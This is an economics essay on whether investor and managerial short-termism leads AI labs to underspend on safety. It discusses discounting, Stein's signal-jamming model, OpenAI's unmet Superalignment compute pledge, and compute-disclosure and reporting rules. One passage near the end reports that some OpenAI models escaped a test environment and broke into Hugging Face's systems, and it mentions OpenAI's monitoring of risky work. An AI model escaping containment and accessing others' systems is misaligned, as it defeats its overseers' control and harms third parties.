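# Short-termism among investors and managers as a cause of too little spending on AI safety

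## What short-termism is and how it could reduce safety spending

Short-termism, which economists also call corporate myopia, means giving up investments that are worth more than they cost in order to improve near-term results. The textbook case is a manufacturer that skips maintenance to hit a quarterly profit target. The complaint is old (Keynes compared the stock market to a casino in 1936), and it has mostly concerned factories, research budgets and market share. More recently, critics have applied it to companies that develop artificial intelligence, particularly to their spending on safety.

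Frontier labs, the companies that develop AI models at or near the highest level of ability, put some of their money, staff and computing power into finding, understanding and reducing the dangers of their own systems. For example, they test a model before release or study why it behaves as it does. Safety spending includes both these resources and the income a lab gives up when it delays a release to do this work properly.

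According to the short-termism argument, AI companies spend too little on safety because their owners and managers focus on the near future. A venture capital fund typically has about ten years to return its investors' money, a listed company reports every quarter, and a chief executive may not expect to be in the job in six years' time. Safety work costs money now, but much of its benefit comes from preventing a disaster years later, when these people may have sold their shares or moved on. They therefore spend less on it than they would if they expected to still be there. The argument doesn't apply to all safety work, because customers will pay straight away for a model that reliably does what they ask.

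### Discounting

A discount rate is the yearly rate at which someone marks down a future gain or loss to give its value today. The formula is short:

present value = future amount ÷ (1 + r)^t

where r is the discount rate and t the number of years. Take a harm of $100 billion that will arrive in 20 years. At 3% the divisor is 1.03 multiplied by itself twenty times, about 1.8, and the harm is worth about $55 billion today. At 15% the divisor is over 16 and the same harm is worth about $6 billion. A precaution that would prevent it for $20 billion is a bargain at the lower rate and a waste of money at the higher one. Time does most of the work here: if the harm were only two years away, the two rates would give $94 billion and $76 billion, and the precaution would pass easily at both.

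Governments also discount the future, using a social discount rate that is meant for effects on everyone and is usually a few per cent a year. Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) rebuilt the British rate from its parts for the Treasury, whose Green Book guides officials in appraising public projects. The review allowed 0.5% a year for plain impatience, added just under 1.9% because people will probably be richer later and value an extra pound less, and subtracted 0.5% for the chance of a rare economic disaster, which makes savings more valuable. The result was 1.875%, rounded up to 2% after a comparison with bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance. A further 1% for the ordinary riskiness of public projects brought the total to 3% after inflation. The Treasury announced in September 2026 that it would lower its rate, according to Reuters' *Britain eases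 infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026); the University of York (2026) gives the change as 3.5% to 3%.

Freeman and Groom make an exception for projects that pay off most when society is in serious trouble, such as preparing for pandemics. They recommend a discount rate of only 1.5% for these projects, because help is worth more to people who have just become much poorer. Precautions against an AI catastrophe seem to fit that description. For projects big enough to change the economy's growth rate, Freeman and Groom would rather officials work out the effects on welfare explicitly than use a standard rate.

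The United States has gone in the opposite direction. In 2023 it revised Circular A-4, its guidance to agencies, to set a central discount rate of 2% and drop an older 7% rate that represented the return on capital, according to the journal article *Circular A-4* (2025). The government rescinded the revision in January 2025, according to Cordes (2026), who was one of the revision's peer reviewers. This restored the 2003 version, which uses 3% for effects on consumption and 7% for effects on investment (EDGI, *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*). The White House office that reviews regulations applies the 7% rate when it totals the costs and savings of deregulation (OIRA, *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*). So governments are not always more patient than companies.

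### The rates that companies use

The cost of capital is the yearly return that investors require for funding a company. The hurdle rate is the minimum return that the company's managers require from a project before they approve it. In theory the two should match, since a project that earns more than investors require makes the company more valuable.

In practice managers set higher hurdle rates, the minimum returns they require from projects. Poterba and Summers (1995), in *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates*, surveyed the heads of Fortune 1,000 firms in the autumn of 1990. The average hurdle rate was 12.2% after inflation, clearly above shareholders' average return over the previous half-century and far above the return on debt. The executives also believed that their firms had shorter horizons than competitors in Europe and especially Asia, although their opinions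 are weak evidence of how those competitors behaved.

Thirty years later, *Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) provided better data. A team read 74,000 paragraphs from listed companies' calls with analysts between 2002 and 2021, looking for managers who explicitly stated their hurdle rate or cost of capital. In 2014, for example, the software company Intuit put its cost of capital at 9% to 9.5% and its hurdle rate at 15%. Across the sample, the average hurdle rate was 15.7%, while managers put their cost of capital at 8.4% on average.

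More than half of the seven-point gap between the hurdle and the cost of capital arises because many companies leave head-office costs out of a project's forecast and raise the hurdle to make up for them. Where Gormsen and Huber could be sure that the forecast included all such costs, the average hurdle was 11.5%, which leaves a gap of about three points. *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025), a later summary, gives the same average gap. In the United States the gap grew from three points in 2002 to five in 2020, largely because the cost of capital fell and managers didn't lower their hurdles. Most firms change the hurdle less than once in five years. Firms also act on the hurdles they give analysts. When the gap widens by one point, a firm's investment rate over the next year falls by about 0.8 points.

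The table compares these rates with the official ones, using the same $100 billion harm in 20 years. Company rates from the analyst calls include inflation and government rates do not, so the table shows the company rates after subtracting 2% a year.

| Yearly rate after inflation | Where it comes from | Value of the harm today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Freeman and Groom, for projects that insure society against disaster | $74 billion |
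| 2% | US guidance of 2023, since rescinded | $67 billion |
| 3% | New British headline rate; lower US rate | $55 billion |
| 6.3% | Average perceived cost of capital, from Gormsen and Huber | $30 billion |
| 7% | Higher US rate | $26 billion |
| 9.3% | Average hurdle rate with all head-office costs in the forecast, from Gormsen and Huber | $17 billion |
| 12.2% | Average hurdle rate in 1990, from Poterba and Summers | $10 billion |

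The drop from $55 billion to $30 billion follows from the return that investors require from risky companies, and would happen even if managers weren't short-sighted. Only the further drop to $17 billion comes from the margin that managers add, and there are reasonable explanations for that too. Many managers told analysts that a steady, high hurdle rate stops executives from expanding their businesses for their own benefit. Jagannathan, Meier and Tarhan, in *The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting*, argue that the margin reflects the value of being able to delay an investment. If a company can wait and learn more, starting a project now must be worth more than waiting, and the project must also return more than the cost of capital. This makes sense for a new factory but less for a safety measure, because the danger may arrive while the company waits.

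Most firms in the sample use a single hurdle rate for all projects, which is a more awkward problem for safety work. Such a company will require the same return from a precaution against disaster as from a new product line, even though the precaution is more like insurance. The findings don't show whether frontier labs do this. The sample consists of listed companies and ends in 2021, so it doesn't include OpenAI or Anthropic.

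### Why a short-term owner might not matter

According to standard finance theory, an investor who plans to sell their shares next month still cares what happens to the company in 20 years, because next month's buyer will care and pay accordingly.

Froot, Perold and Stein, in *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons*, give the example of a manufacturer that spends $100 million on modernising its plant. Savings start only after two years, but their present value is $300 million. If investors understand the project, the company's market value rises by $200 million on the day of the announcement, so even shareholders who sell that day share in the gain. By the same logic, a lab's share price should fall today if it neglects a danger 20 years away. Short holding periods therefore do not lead to short-termism unless something else also goes wrong.

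Froot and colleagues look at two candidates, one of which is excess volatility. If traders buy and sell based on mood, prices swing more than the news justifies, investors demand a higher return for the extra risk, and the cost of capital rises. Froot and colleagues find little sign of excess volatility. American share trading had grown enormously by the 1980s, yet the market moved more than 10% in a single month only three times that decade, compared with seven times in the 1970s. Germany and Switzerland had very high turnover but below-average volatility.

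The more promising explanation is an information gap between managers and shareholders. Suppose a company raises its research budget by $100 million for a project that will bring in $300 million. Its shareholders can't see the project, only that profits are down by $100 million, so they wonder whether the existing business is getting worse. It is rational for them to mark the shares down, which gives a manager who cares about today's share price a reason to cancel a good project.

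This can happen only if managers care about the current share price, outsiders are worse than managers at telling good spending from bad, and the price reacts to current profits. Froot and colleagues find reasonable evidence for the last two. Share prices fell by about 3% on average when American companies announced that they would issue new shares, and rose by about 3% when they announced buybacks, which suggests that outsiders know less than managers. Publishing the research budget wouldn't close this gap, because the total doesn't show which projects are good. Short-term trading can also widen the gap, because someone who will sell in a few weeks gains more from guessing the next profit announcement than from studying a research programme whose worth other traders won't recognise for years. In a formal model that Froot and Stein built with David Scharfstein in 1992, traders with short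 horizons can end up ignoring a company's real prospects altogether.

Froot and colleagues acknowledge that this case is circumstantial. They checked whether the conditions for underinvestment hold and did not measure underinvestment itself. Their account predicts that managers will cut spending that outsiders can't easily assess, and a good deal of safety research seems to fit that description. A new factory is fairly safe from cuts because it shows up on the balance sheet. In Stein's earlier model of the problem, companies distort a number that outsiders use to judge them, a form of signal-jamming, and they do so even when investors expect it. The account fits AI labs imperfectly. One bad quarter hardly moves the share price of a start-up drug company, because its value lies in experiments that are still running, and a young lab with large losses is in much the same position. But a company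 that must keep selling new shares to raise money has an unusually strong reason to care about its current share price.

*The Inefficient Markets Hypothesis* (Hellwig, 2026) explains short-termism without assuming any failing by managers. Everyone in the model is rational and looks ahead, and the only flaw is that share prices overreact to news. Early shareholders invest in a firm, then either sell it to later ones or close it down. Because of the overreaction, they shut viable projects when the market turns pessimistic, and they invest too much at the outset because they hope to sell to optimists. The second result suggests that heavy spending on AI does not prove its backers are patient.

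### Outsiders and rivals

Even a perfect share price would reflect only what shareholders stand to gain or lose. Hellwig notes that efficient markets align shareholders' interests with society's only when there is no market power and there are no externalities. An externality is a harm or benefit to other people that the decision-maker neither pays for nor gets paid for.

With AI, the gap between what a precaution is worth to a company's owners and what it is worth to society could be very large. Suppose a precaution costs $100 billion and halves a 10% chance of catastrophe, removing five percentage points of risk. If the catastrophe would wipe out a company worth $1 trillion, the precaution is worth $50 billion to the owners, half of what it costs. If society would lose $50 trillion, the same precaution is worth $2.5 trillion to society. The owners would turn it down even if they had a discount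 rate of zero and intended to hold their shares forever, so making them more patient would not close any of the gap.

With different numbers, only the owners' horizons matter. Suppose the company is worth $4 trillion, the catastrophe would hurt only its owners, and the danger is ten years away. The precaution will be worth $200 billion in ten years, which is about $149 billion today at a 3% discount rate and $49 billion at 15%. Patient owners, who use the lower rate, would therefore pay the $100 billion, while impatient owners would not. This is short-termism, and more patient investors would solve the problem.

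Races between rivals are another cause. A lab whose owners are patient and would bear the whole loss themselves may still skimp on safety if a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead. Economists have built separate models of this situation. A lab that releases an AI model too early looks the same from outside whatever the cause, but the remedies are very different: longer-term investors for short horizons, liability or regulation for externalities, and some kind of agreement or common rule for races.

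Some labs, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are public benefit corporations, whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. This lets directors consider harm to outsiders, but it doesn't stop investors from pressing for quick results or rivals from rushing.

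## Spending that investors cannot see: Stein's model and OpenAI's computing pledge

In the model in Stein (1989), *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, managers cut good investments even though investors are rational and see through inflated profits. The more managers care about today's share price, the more they cut. Many economists in the 1980s thought instead that a manager who wanted a high share price had no reason to sacrifice the future. They reasoned that inflated profits would not fool investors, so the only way to raise the price was to make the company worth more. Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that short-termism was a problem only where managers cared too little about the share price.

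### How the model works

In Stein's model, a company's natural earnings are what it would earn if its managers did nothing to make the figures look better. These earnings have a permanent part and a temporary part. A change in the permanent part lasts, as when the company wins a customer who stays. The temporary part is luck, such as a warm summer for an ice-cream maker, and doesn't help predict next year's earnings. Neither managers nor investors can observe the two parts separately.

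Managers can raise this year's earnings by borrowing from next year's. They don't go to a bank for this. They skip an investment that would have paid off later, or sell something before it has reached its full value:

reported earnings = natural earnings + b − c(last year's b)

Here b is the amount borrowed this year, and c(b) is the income the company loses next year as a result. The first dollar costs 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the return investors require, so borrowing it does the company no harm. After that, managers have to give up better and better projects, so each further dollar costs more. The company is worth most when b is zero.

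Stein's model depends on investors being unable to see b. If a company gives its clients extra attention, or keeps prices low to win market share, investors see only higher costs or thinner margins. Safety spending is probably similar, since it consists largely of salaries and computing time.

To value the company, investors work out how much borrowing from future earnings is in the managers' interest and subtract it from reported earnings. They average the corrected figures for past years, giving the latest year a weight w. This weight is close to zero if earnings are mostly luck, and close to one if the permanent part of earnings changes so quickly that old figures are out of date. An extra dollar of earnings today raises investors' forecast for every future year by w dollars, which adds w/r dollars to the company's market value, where r is the discount rate. With w at 0.3 and r at 10%,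 that is $3.

The managers own shares and sell a fraction π of them at today's price, keeping the rest. (The letter has nothing to do with circles.) Stein also offers other interpretations of π, such as the chance of a takeover or the company's need to issue new shares. When managers decide how much to borrow, they take the investors' correction as given. One more borrowed dollar brings them a dollar of earnings now plus a better price on the shares they sell, and they bear only part of next year's cost. They stop borrowing when

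c′(b) = (1 + r) ÷ (1 − π) × (1 + πw/r)

where c′(b) is next year's cost of the last dollar borrowed. If π is zero, this cost is 1 + r and managers make every worthwhile investment. If π is above zero, they skip some.

Stein suggests reading c′(b) as one plus the company's hurdle rate. If r is 10% and w is 0.5, managers who sell 1% of their shares each year will demand a return of about 17% from investments that outsiders can't see, and managers who sell 10% will demand 83%. The 17% is close to the average that Gormsen and Huber found, so even a slight concern for the share price could in principle produce the whole margin that companies report. However, head-office costs explain much of that margin.

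Managers have a reason to borrow from future earnings whatever investors expect. If investors expected no borrowing, they would take reported earnings at face value, and any manager could raise the share price by skipping a project. If investors do expect borrowing, they will subtract it from reported earnings even when it never took place, and so undervalue the company of a manager who refuses to do it. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

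### Evidence for and against

The model is hard to test, because managers are least likely to cut the investments that show up clearly in accounts. Stein shows that two popular pieces of evidence against short-termism are weaker than they look. One is that share prices tend to rise when companies announce more investment, which Jensen took to mean that managers have no reason to hold back. But managers who set too high a hurdle rate announce only excellent projects, so investors should be especially pleased by their announcements.

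Jensen also pointed to start-ups such as Genentech, which had high share prices while they invested heavily and lost money. Stein replies that such companies have a low w, so their managers gain little by inflating profits. He quotes a joke among analysts of high-tech start-ups, which a money manager told him: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Managers of mature companies have more to gain from inflating profits.

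The closest thing to direct evidence in the paper concerns Analog Devices, a chipmaker that began funding small technology firms in 1980. At first the firms' losses didn't appear in Analog's income statement. In 1985 a change in accounting standards required Analog to include them, and its spending on such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its own research budget kept growing. The investments were presumably as good as before, and only their effect on reported profit had changed. Stein treats this as suggestive, which seems right for evidence from a single company.

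A loss-making lab that keeps selling new shares probably has a high π and a low w. Its investors may watch revenue growth or the quality of the latest model instead of profit. Stein's model deals only with earnings, but the same reasoning should apply to any number that helps predict a company's value and that managers can improve by neglecting something less visible.

### A worked example: the safety budget

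The numbers in this simplified version are made up. A lab spends s million dollars on safety this year, and this later brings the company a benefit worth 20√s million in today's money. The square root means that each extra million does less good than the one before. Investors see the lab's profit but not s. For each dollar by which profit disappoints them, they mark the company down by k dollars. The manager puts weight a on today's share price and the remaining 1 − a on the company's long-run value, and chooses the budget at which

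10/√s = 1 + ak/(1 − a)

The left side is the benefit from the last dollar of safety spending. On the right, the 1 is the dollar spent and the other term is the penalty from a lower share price. For a manager who ignores the share price, a is zero, so √s is 10 and the budget is $100 million. If a is 0.25 and k is 3, the right side is 2, so √s is 5 and the budget is $25 million. Investors can do the same calculation, so they expect $25 million.

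| Weight on today's share price (k = 3) | Safety budget | Later benefit | Net gain to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $200 million | $100 million |
| 0.1 | $56 million | $150 million | $94 million |
| 0.25 | $25 million | $100 million | $75 million |
| 0.5 | $6 million | $50 million | $44 million |

Suppose the manager with a weight of 0.25 considers restoring the budget to $100 million. The company's long-run value would rise by $25 million, which the manager weights at about $19 million. But profit would be $75 million below what investors expected. They would conclude that the business was doing badly and mark the company down by $225 million, which the manager weights at about $56 million. So the manager leaves the budget where it is. The company is worth $25 million less than it could be, and the cut doesn't raise its share price, because investors had already allowed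 for it.

Now suppose that investors can see the safety budget and know what it is worth. When the lab raises the budget from $25 million to $100 million, they understand why profit has fallen and count the later benefit, so the company's market value rises by $25 million. The best budget for today's share price is now also the best one for the long run, so the manager chooses $100 million whatever the value of a.

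Investors need both to see a lab's safety budget and to tell useful safety work from useless work. If they can only see the budget, the lab could label almost any spending as safety. Froot and colleagues made the same point about research budgets in general.

Even with informed investors, the externality would remain. If the benefit to everyone were ten times as large, 200√s, the best budget for society would be $10 billion, but the manager would still choose $100 million.

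### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. The goal was to solve the core technical problems within four years. OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" in its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Compute is computing power, mostly time on specialised chips.

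The pledge's wording is ambiguous. "Secured to date" seems to fix the amount at a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If that power doubled every year, the pledged amount would be a tenth of the total after one year and a fortieth after three. The South China Morning Post reported the pledge as 20% of the power that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to mean a fifth of everything the company would own. OpenAI also expected many teams to contribute, so it could arguably count work done outside the new team toward the pledge.

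Ten months later, Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never got close to 20%. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it received far less through OpenAI's ordinary computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget meetings.

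According to one source, nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first, with most of the computing power coming in the last year. The team published an experiment in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but the source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

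Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team and gave its roughly 25 remaining members other jobs in the company. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that OpenAI responded that it was integrating the work more deeply with its research teams and had begun doing so weeks earlier.

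OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions about the pledge, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike. They wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model, and called for rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. Mixing safety researchers with other staff isn't obviously bad for safety. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes took seriously the possibility that it might be a good idea, but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical.

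### Signal-jamming or competition for chips?

Some of this looks like Stein's model. OpenAI made its pledge publicly, but outsiders could not see how many chips the team received and had no agreed way to check whether the company was keeping its word. Although the pledge covered four years, the team had to win its computing power again every quarter.

However, Stein's managers cut spending to raise a profit figure that investors watch, and OpenAI was a private company that didn't publish quarterly profits. More importantly, OpenAI had already secured these chips, so turning the team down didn't save money but left the chips free for someone else in the company.

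How well Stein's model fits depends on how OpenAI used the chips. If it used them to serve ChatGPT customers, they brought in revenue immediately, and the case is close to the one Stein describes. If it used them to train a model for release a year or two later, it was choosing one slow investment over another, so impatience would explain little and a race with rival labs would explain more. Kahn's article doesn't establish which it was.

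Office politics may also have mattered. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023, and Altman was soon back in charge. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems got worse after that, and some said that in Sutskever it had lost the one person with enough influence to get it chips. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. Neither account involves pressure from investors. All these sources spoke anonymously, and because they were close to the team, they may have known little about the other demands on OpenAI's budget.

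Another mismatch is that investors in Stein's model correctly guess how much managers will cut. Fortune presented it as a revelation that OpenAI had not provided the promised chips, which suggests that at least some outsiders had believed the promise. If investors believed it too, OpenAI misled them, which is a simpler problem than signal-jamming.

On this evidence, competition for chips is the better explanation. But the episode does support Stein's assumption that investors cannot see some of a company's spending. For ten months OpenAI gave the team far less than most readers of the announcement would have expected, and no public figures showed this.

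### What outsiders can see now

Labs now publish a little more. In September 2026 Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6% of the computing power Anthropic devoted to AI research and development between 13 and 20 July.

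That figure covers a single week, and it is a share of research computing, not of all the computing Anthropic does. Anthropic also noted that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A lab could therefore have a large safety staff and still report a small share. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures, which would help because it currently checks its own figures.

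Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports OpenAI's figure that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this. It had also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. The 20% is unrelated to the 2023 pledge, which was for a share of the company's computing power.

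OpenAI was responding to problems that had already occurred. In July 2026 some of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. In August OpenAI couldn't rule out that an unreleased model had reached the most serious level of cyber risk in its own safety rules. Even a manager with a horizon of a few months would spend money on these problems. By announcing the cost, OpenAI also gave investors the explanation they lack in Stein's model.

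Investors can learn less about safety from company accounts. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates from one frontier lab's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its spending on computing went to something other than serving paying customers. The figure doesn't separate research on safety from research on making models more capable. Gan also cites a 2026 filing in which Anthropic describes its computing power as a single pool that it can direct to research, model development, customers or internal use. If a lab can reassign chips this easily, investors may not learn much about the next year from one week's figure.

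Several researchers want audited figures. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that labs regularly report how much computing power goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out a procedure for such reporting. Each lab would log every job it runs on its chips, with details such as the user, the model and the hours of chip time. Auditors would check the logs for hidden or mislabelled work, and the lab would publish the totals. Dean and Larsen think the basic version would fail if labs tried hard to cheat, but that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%.

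These proposals are meant to help slow down AI development. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the line between safety and capability work is fuzzy, and that labs may redescribe their projects to avoid having them counted as capability work. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. That is sensible for slowing development, but it would tend to understate safety spending. Investors who wanted to know what a lab's safety work was worth would still have to look at the work itself.

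### How much safety research would be enough?

To judge whether 6% is too little for a lab to spend, we need something to compare it with. Gan offers one possible comparison, a model in which a regulator divides a lab's computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. The starting split is 50%, 5% and 45%, so safety gets about 9% of all research computing, somewhat more than Anthropic reported for its week in July. Gan also mentions a much more demanding standard from Bengio and colleagues, who in 2024 called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

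The scenario runs for 18 months, from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the top human experts. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The regulator then moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of normal service, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 51%. If the initial risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. The percentages depend on judgements built into the scenario, and Gan doesn't present them as forecasts.

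Taking the computing power from capability research also slows AI development, which gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new level of ability arrives. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that become free when the research is finished. In Gan's main case, it is better to take the computing power from customers if they would receive more than 63.5% of all computing power afterwards. It is better to take it from capability research if that research starts with more than about 64%. Using the accounts with the 73% figure, Gan concludes that a lab should take the extra safety computing from capability research.

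Gan finds that customer-funded safety research should come early, when it can make all the later steps safer. Of Gan's findings, this one bears most directly on short-termism. Early spending hurts a lab's current results before anyone can see the benefit, so Stein's managers would be tempted to put it off. Still, a gap between Gan's recommended share and a real lab's share would not measure short-termism, because the regulator in the model cares about harm to everyone, and even a lab with very patient owners might not.

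### When publishing more makes things worse

*The Real Costs of Disclosure* (Edmans, Heinle and Huang, 2013) shows how more disclosure can backfire as a remedy for spending that investors can't see. The paper distinguishes hard information, such as earnings, which a company can prove, from soft information, such as the quality of its culture, which it can't.

In their model, a good company can make an investment that pays off in the long run but raises the chance of poor earnings this year. A bad company always has poor earnings. If the manager publishes earnings, outsiders can tell good companies from bad ones more easily, and they provide money on better terms. But the manager of a good company then worries about being mistaken for a bad one, and invests less. This happens because outsiders see the earnings but not the value of the investment. If they saw both, or neither, the manager would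 invest fully.

A company might try to avoid this by promising not to publish its earnings. Google refused to give earnings forecasts when it went public, saying that short-term targets would serve its shareholders poorly. But in the model, a manager with good earnings will publish them anyway, so investors treat not publishing as a bad sign, and eventually every manager publishes. Edmans and colleagues conclude that a legal limit on disclosure could sometimes help, although the right limit would differ between companies.

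For AI labs, this is a reason to be careful with a single safety percentage. A lab could raise its percentage by running large, unhelpful safety experiments while cutting back on work that uses few chips, such as careful reviews before a release. Publishing nothing about safety is also a problem, because labs that sell shares to the public must still publish their profits. Investors would then see the higher profits that come from cutting safety work, but nothing about the work that was lost. An audited percentage together with an expert judgement of the work would bring outsiders closer to knowing both how much a lab devotes to safety and how good that work is.

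### Companies with less reason to cut

Cutting research can also give investors useful information. In *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior*, Aghamolla, Fang and Fu (2022) consider a company whose share price has fallen for reasons that its managers, but not its investors, know are temporary. The managers cut research to report better earnings, which a company in lasting trouble would find too costly to do. The higher earnings can therefore help investors distinguish the two kinds of company, whereas in Stein's model investors learn nothing from the cuts. A company with very strong earnings doesn't need this signal and can leave its research budget alone.

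Aghamolla and colleagues tested this using a scandal in American mutual funds. In September 2003 regulators began investigating several fund companies for illegal trading. Customers withdrew their money, so the funds had to sell shares, which pushed down the share prices of companies unconnected to the scandal. Companies in which these funds owned more shares were more likely to reach or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts by cutting research. An increase of one standard deviation in the funds' ownership raised the likelihood by 16.4 percentage points, compared with an average likelihood of 11.2% across the sample.

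Among companies with high exposure to these funds, research cuts went together with narrowly meeting the forecast, but not with beating it by more than three cents a share. Investors reacted well when exposed companies met their forecasts in this way, and their shares did better over the next three years than those of comparable firms. That suggests investors were right to see these companies as healthy. It is weaker evidence that the cuts themselves helped, since healthy companies would probably have done better anyway. Even in the model, companies invest less than they would if they did not have to prove their health to investors, and managers who care more about the short-term share price make more of these cuts.

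A frontier lab with fast-growing revenue may resemble the strong company. If investors are already impressed, its managers gain little by cutting the safety budget. The danger of such cuts is greater at a lab that has just disappointed investors. If a struggling lab convinced investors that it was sound by cutting safety research, its shareholders might even gain, but anyone harmed by the missing research would not benefit from the higher share price.

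Customers also give a lab a reason not to cut safety spending. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that provides an AI model and several competing businesses that build on it. In one example, a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency's reputation suffers, so it will pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes. The provider can then profit from safety work even if nobody blames it for the errors.

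Competition makes the businesses spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little, because it pays the full cost of the improvement but bargains over fees with each customer, and the customers keep some of the gain. In the model, a legal minimum for safety raises spending, but a strict one lowers profits and could drive the provider out of the market.

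Demand of this kind protects safety work that customers notice. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors that become rarer with more training data and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The provider in the model underspends because part of the benefit goes to other companies, and longer-term investors would not change that. Impatience is not a cause, because the model has no long delay between spending and benefit.

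## Quarterly reporting: the evidence and the 2026 proposal to relax it

On 5 May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, proposed letting listed companies report their results twice a year instead of four times. President Trump had called for this in September 2025, saying it would save money and let managers concentrate on running their companies (Ho, 2025, *SEC to Revisit Semiannual Reporting After Trump's Call for Change*). If quarterly reports are a main cause of short-termism, dropping the requirement would be an unusually cheap remedy, but the evidence that managers chase profit forecasts is much stronger than the evidence that reporting less often would stop them.

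American companies have filed quarterly reports since 1970. They file three a year, on Form 10-Q, plus an annual report. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) would let a company replace the three quarterly reports with one six-month report containing the same kinds of information. The company would opt in by ticking a box on its annual report and couldn't change its choice until the next one (Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*, 2026). The SEC estimates that switching would save a company $198,000 a year, which is trivial for a frontier lab.

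The length of the reporting period could affect which projects a manager accepts. Suppose a company spends $10 million in February on a project that brings in $12 million in May. Its first-quarter report would show a $10 million loss on the project, while a half-year report would show a $2 million gain. A manager who worries about the next report might therefore refuse the project under quarterly reporting but accept it under half-yearly reporting. If the income arrived ten years later, both reports would show only the cost.

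The SEC writes that reporting frequency is less likely to affect investments meant to pay off in five or ten years, and that executives' pay or companies' own profit forecasts may matter more. This weakens the case that the proposed rule would help with long-term risks.

### Chasing profit forecasts

*The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed about 400 financial executives on how they manage reported profits. Of these, 78% said they would give up at least a little long-term value to make profits smoother from year to year. Most of that group would accept only a small sacrifice, but about a quarter of all the executives would accept a moderate one. To reach a profit target, 80% would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even if it meant a small loss of value.

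A striking number of executives admitted this, but the survey doesn't measure how much they actually cut. An executive who would sacrifice "a small amount" of value might do it rarely.

Stephen Terry's *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (2023) compares companies whose profits just met analysts' forecasts with those that just missed. A company that beats the forecast by a cent a share should be much like one that misses by a cent, unless managers did something to meet the forecast. Terry finds that research spending grew more slowly at the companies that just met forecasts, and that these companies later innovated less. Executives whose companies just missed were paid less, which gave them a personal reason to avoid a miss.

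Terry then builds a model of the whole economy to estimate the total effect. In the model, the pressure slows growth by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, which is small but compounds. It also does some good by restraining managers who would otherwise spend too much on expanding their companies.

### When companies have to report more often

Neither of these studies shows what would happen if companies reported less often. For that we need evidence from rule changes. The SEC's main evidence comes from the United States between 1950 and 1970, when companies moved from annual to half-yearly and then to quarterly reports. In *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (2018), Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam found that investment fell after companies began reporting more often. Alquist and Lewis (2026), in *Economic Analysis of the SEC's Proposed Rule on Semiannual Reporting*,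 put the fall at 1.5% to 1.9% of total assets, which is $15 million to $19 million for a company with $1 billion of assets.

That is a large effect, and Kraft and colleagues think short-termism explains it best. Some of the lost investment may have been wasteful, since more frequent reports also make it easier for shareholders to spot bad projects. The bigger problem is that the data are old, and the SEC itself warns that investors, technology and markets have changed dramatically since the period they cover.

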